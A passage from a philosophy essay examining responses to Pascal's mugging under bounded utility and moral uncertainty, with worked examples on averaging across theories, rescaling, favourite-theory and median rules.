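Forethought's draft acknowledges a version of this problem. If the theory applied to whole lives, it would favour helping people with very unusual lives over helping people who are worse off but have more common lives. MacAskill therefore prefers to apply it to experiences. This helps people with ordinary lives who have some rare experiences, but common experiences still count for less.

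He also offers a more speculative reply based on Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. If this continuity doesn't need a causal link, then a person far away with a mind just like mine is, to some degree, a continuation of me. Few people object when the value of an experience depends on what else happens in the same life, so it might also be acceptable for that value to depend on the experiences of such a distant person. But two strangers who enjoy the same symphony have no such continuity, and on the Saturation View each one's enjoyment still reduces the value of the other's.

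### Structure chosen for its results

MacAskill is open about choosing parts of the theory for the conclusions they produce. By default, Forethought's draft treats types and the distances between them as mathematical structures "that generate the axiology we want". It leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could replace them.

The clearest example is the theory's stipulation that barely good experiences, however many there are, can illuminate only a small part of the landscape. Without it, a large enough variety of barely good lives might be better than any world of excellent ones, which is a form of the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill's main defence of the stipulation is that it fits our considered judgements, including the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is false.

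He also has an independent argument that barely good experiences may really be less varied than very good ones. A bicycle ride can be barely enjoyable, but a flash of creative insight can't. The argument doesn't work for whole lives, because a barely good life can contain great joys and terrible suffering that almost cancel out.

The overall bound doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does need the ceilings to have a finite sum. Here too, Forethought's draft says that one can either look for independent grounds or defend the structure because it leads to an attractive theory. Choosing premises partly for their results is normal in ethics, and it would be harmless here if the choice were also supported by some judgement other than that we should refuse muggers. The ceiling on each type is supported in this way by the judgement that no number of copies could be better than a varied world.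 For the finite sum, MacAskill's independent reason is that there is "only so much evaluative terrain to be illuminated". If the possible kinds of joy are endless, that reason fails, and the complaint about motive applies to the finite sum.

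## Allowing for doubt about the bound

None of the reasons for a ceiling on value is conclusive, so anyone who adopts a ceiling should have some doubt about it. Suppose an agent has 99% credence that the right ceiling is worth 10¹⁰ lives and 1% credence that it is worth 10²⁰. If the agent averages over the two theories as it would over possible outcomes, its choices will depend almost entirely on the higher ceiling, despite its 1% credence in it.

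### Doubt about the height

Assume that saving one life counts equally on both theories. The best possible outcome is then worth 10¹⁰ lives on one theory and 10²⁰ on the other, so the agent's effective ceiling is

0.99 × 10¹⁰ + 0.01 × 10²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸ lives

The refusal threshold for giving up one life falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸. A mugger whose promise has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ could never persuade an agent who was certain of the lower ceiling, but he can persuade an agent with this doubt by promising about 10¹⁸ lives. The agent will refuse him whatever he promises only if its credence in the higher ceiling is below about 1 in 10,000.

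An agent can be certain that there is a ceiling but so unsure of its height that the agent effectively has none. Suppose its credence is ½ in a ceiling of 10¹⁰ lives, ¼ in 10¹¹, ⅛ in 10¹², and so on. Each term in the average ceiling is five times the one before, so the average is infinite. The agent avoids this only if its credences fall fast enough to outweigh the rising ceilings, and few people have opinions that precise.

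Much depends on the assumption that one life counts equally under each theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a "common ground" approach, which compares moral theories using the points on which they agree. If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, it is natural to count a unit of welfare equally under both. Two theories that disagree only about the upper bound on utility agree about small numbers of lives, so it seems natural to give those lives the same value under both.

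The agent could instead give the best possible outcome the same value on both theories. One life would then be worth about 10⁻¹⁰ of that outcome on the first theory and 10⁻²⁰ on the second. The average is close to 10⁻¹⁰, so the threshold would hardly change and the lower ceiling would determine it.

### Doubt about whether there is a bound

Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent with any credence in an unbounded theory should be a fanatic, even if the theory is false. They make three assumptions:

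- Each theory in which the agent has some credence ranks prospects by expected utility.
- The agent's own preferences also follow expected utility.
- If every one of these theories ranks A at least as high as B, the agent does too, and if one of them also ranks A strictly higher, the agent prefers A.

These are the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, with moral theories in place of people. The agent's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities,

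u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where every weight is positive. If u₁ has no ceiling, α₁u₁ has none either, however small α₁ is. The other terms can't restore a ceiling unless one of them falls without limit as the payoff grows, and Beckstead and Thomas set aside theories on which more of the good in question could be that bad. So u is unbounded and the agent is a fanatic.

The argument holds however a unit of value on one theory compares with a unit on another, because any positive weights give the same result. The weights do affect how much the mugger must promise. In the table, one life counts equally on every theory, so the weights are the agent's credences. The agent puts the rest of its credence in a ceiling of 10¹⁰ lives and gives the mugger's promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶.

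| Credence in another theory | Refusal threshold for one life | Promise that persuades the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ | None |
| One in a million, ceiling of 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ | None |
| 1%, ceiling of 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ lives |
| One in a million, no ceiling | Zero | 10²² lives |
| 1%, no ceiling | Zero | 10¹⁸ lives |

Smaller-scale choices may not change. With a one-in-a-million credence in an unbounded theory and the hyperbolic curve for the bounded one, the agent still prefers saving 10 billion people for sure to an even chance of saving a trillion. On the unbounded theory, the gamble is better by 490 billion lives, but weighting by the credence reduces this to 490,000. That is less than the sure rescue's advantage on the bounded theory, which is about 50 million.

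The third assumption is most plausible when the odds of each outcome are the same whichever theory is true. A recent version of the argument uses bets on the theories themselves. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, a blog post, imagines someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that value is bounded and who can choose one of three options:

- A: 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
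- B: 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
- C: a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value if value is unbounded. (A googol is 10¹⁰⁰.)

B seems better than A because it offers far more value at the same odds. C is better than B for anyone who maximises expected value when value is unbounded. By transitivity, C is better than A.

The weak step is the comparison between A and B. A commenter, Michael O'Connor, objected that it assumes a common scale of value across theories, and that value can't be counted like apples. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument needs only some outcome on the unbounded view that is clearly better than a given outcome on the bounded one. That is a fair reply to someone who accepts at least some comparisons of this kind. But a defender of bounds could say that no outcome on the unbounded view, however good, should outweigh 50,000 units on the bounded view, which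 would cap how much any one theory can influence a decision.

### Making an exception for muggers

A simpler response is to stop looking for a rule that covers every case. Birnbaum (2025), in *Against being fanatical*, compares building a moral theory to fitting a curve to data, with intuitions about cases as the data points and a simple theory as a straight line. Simplicity has only finite weight, so a strong enough intuition can justify bending the line. The resulting rule might be to maximise expected value except in cases of Pascal's mugging. Birnbaum points out that philosophers already accept theories with this structure, such as threshold deontology, which requires people to follow moral rules until the consequences become too bad.

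A commenter replied that threshold deontology at least makes clear what happens on either side of the threshold, whereas this proposal has no worked example. Birnbaum admits that the proposal doesn't specify where muggings begin, and adds that nobody knows where that point is.

The proposal explains how someone could reasonably reject fanaticism, but it doesn't answer the argument from doubt. A person who thinks the exception is probably justified must still decide how to act given the chance that it isn't. If they average over that possibility too, a large enough promise will again persuade them. To avoid this, they would need to justify a second exception, to the rule for handling moral doubt.

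### Rescaling the theories

One such reason is that no theory should gain influence just because its numbers are larger. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed stretching or shrinking each theory's scale so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same on all of them. When there are only two options, this means choosing the one favoured by the theories with more total credence. An agent who is 99% sure that utility has a low ceiling then keeps the wallet.

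When each theory's values are scaled to the same range, adding a third option can let the less credible theory decide. Suppose the wallet is worth one life, and the mugger promises 10¹⁹ lives with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. On the unbounded theory, paying is worth 1,000 lives and keeping the wallet is worth one. On the bounded theory, with its ceiling of 10¹⁰ lives, paying is worth almost nothing. Now add an option that nobody would take, letting 1,000 people die for no reason. The difference between paying and keeping the wallet is then about a thousandth of the range between the best and worst options on the bounded theory, but about half of it on the unbounded theory. An agent with 99% credence in the bounded theory and 1% in the unbounded theory therefore pays, though she would have kept the wallet if there were only two options.

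Fixing one scale for all possible choices would prevent this. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ranges cannot be equalised in this way if a theory is unbounded, since its range is infinite. Rescaling to a common range therefore works for doubt about how high the bound is, but not for doubt about whether there is one.

A later proposal equalises the variance of each theory's values instead of their range. An unbounded theory can have a finite variance, given some way of weighting the possible options. But if the agent uses the same scale in every choice, the unbounded theory has a fixed positive weight, and the weighted sum is still unbounded. To stop the mugger, the agent has to rescale separately for each choice.

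Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that rescaling makes an agent insensitive to real differences in the stakes. Suppose someone divides their credence equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion that advises people to take it easy. Rescaling gives the two equal influence, although the person should presumably give much more weight to helping the poor than to taking it easy.

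### A ceiling on each theory's influence

Another response, which Baker finds more plausible, is to apply a bounded curve to each theory's verdict before averaging. The verdicts are numbers that measure choiceworthiness, the strength of the moral reasons for an option. In one example, the agent has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one.

| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Plain average | Average after the curve |
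|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5 |

The curve levels off at 100, so the million counts as 100 and the agent takes the first option. If each theory has already averaged over possible outcomes, this procedure respects unanimity among the theories, but the agent's own preferences no longer follow expected utility, which violates the second of Beckstead and Thomas's assumptions.

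The curve also shrinks differences between large stakes. Suppose an agent has 49% credence in a theory that favours one option by 100,000, and 51% in a theory that favours another by 10,000. The curve reduces both numbers to about 100, so the agent follows the second theory. A higher ceiling would correct this case, but the same problem would occur with larger numbers.

Baker's other objection is that the agent should also doubt whether to use the curve. If it averages over the rules for handling moral doubt, the rule with no curve dominates the average, because the values it assigns grow with the mugger's promise. This is a serious difficulty, but everyone faces uncertainty about such rules. Someone who averages over moral theories without applying a curve can't be certain of that rule either, and must at some point act on a rule that might be wrong.

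### Following the theory one finds most credible

An agent could avoid averaging altogether by following whichever theory it finds most credible, an approach that *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) defends. An agent with 99% credence in one bounded theory then refuses the mugger as that theory recommends, and never has to compare value across theories.

Acting on the theory with the highest credence works badly for an agent who is also unsure how high the bound is. Suppose the agent divides 99% of its credence equally among 200 possible bounds and gives the last 1% to total utilitarianism with no bound. Each bounded theory gets about 0.5%, so the agent follows the unbounded one. It then acts as a fanatic even though it is 99% sure that fanaticism is false. Grouping the bounded theories together would help, but the agent would then need a rule for choosing among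 their bounds.

Gustafsson has since rejected the view. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an agent with equal credence in two theories who will soon learn of an argument that favours one of them. Suppose the argument will raise the agent's credence in that theory to 60%. The agent will then choose between two options. The first is worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and the second is worth 4 on both.

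The agent follows its favourite theory, so it takes the first option whichever theory the argument favours. Whichever theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so the plan's expected value on that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the second option has a value of 4, so the agent's plan is worse on both theories. This result doesn't require comparing values between the theories.

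Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, suggest ranking options by the credence-weighted median of the theories' evaluations. They prove that a theory with low credence can't dominate under this rule. With 99% credence in bounded theories, the median ignores the unbounded one, and the rule also works well when credence is divided among 200 ceilings. But it gives no weight to an improvement that matters only on a minority theory, even if it makes the option no worse on the others.

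Another way to limit each theory's influence is to divide resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop a bargaining approach that supports splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. A donor with 1% credence in an unbounded theory might then give 1% of their budget to long shots. This limits the loss but doesn't help when the choice is all or nothing.

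### Denying that moral doubt is like factual doubt

*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends averaging across moral theories when their values are comparable and measurable on a suitable scale. The usual argument is that expected utility is the standard way to handle doubt about facts, so moral doubt should be handled the same way. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, objects that one can't simply apply the same formula to moral doubt, because many moral theories imply that one should not always maximise expected utility.

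Some philosophers go further and hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever the person believes about them. If the true theory has a ceiling, the agent should refuse the mugger despite a 1% doubt about the ceiling. If the same view holds for decision theory, it would also answer Baker's objection about doubting the curve.

However, this view gives no usable advice to someone who doesn't know which theory is true. It also implies that, if the true theory is unbounded, an agent who is 99% sure of a ceiling should still pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further objection from Abelard Podgorski. When an agent's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other, ignoring the moral ones can lead to an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.

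### Treating the bound as a preference

On the orthodox view, an upper bound on utility is only a fact about the agent's preferences, so there may be no further fact about value for the agent to doubt.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that people can be wrong about what they most deeply care about, and that someone who denies moral facts exist might also be wrong. The second point is weaker than it seems, because even if there are moral facts, a person's preferences need not follow them in proportion.

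In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins has the agent ask how much it would want an option if a moral theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to that option. Even supposing total utilitarianism to be true, an agent's desire to save more lives could level off. Averaging such desires across theories doesn't make the agent a fanatic, even though total utilitarianism itself is unbounded.

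The drawback is that the agent may refuse the mugger even when it should pay according to every theory it takes seriously, which violates Beckstead and Thomas's third assumption. Makins accepts that such an agent might be open to moral criticism without being irrational.

This suits someone whose bound expresses their own caution about risk. It isn't available to someone who defends the bound as a truth about what is valuable, because that claim could be false. MacAskill defends a bound of this second kind, arguing that near-copies of a life add less and less value. He is also a prominent defender of averaging across moral theories. Anyone who combines these two views and has some credence in an unbounded theory also needs to limit that theory's influence, or they will still pay a mugger who promises enough.
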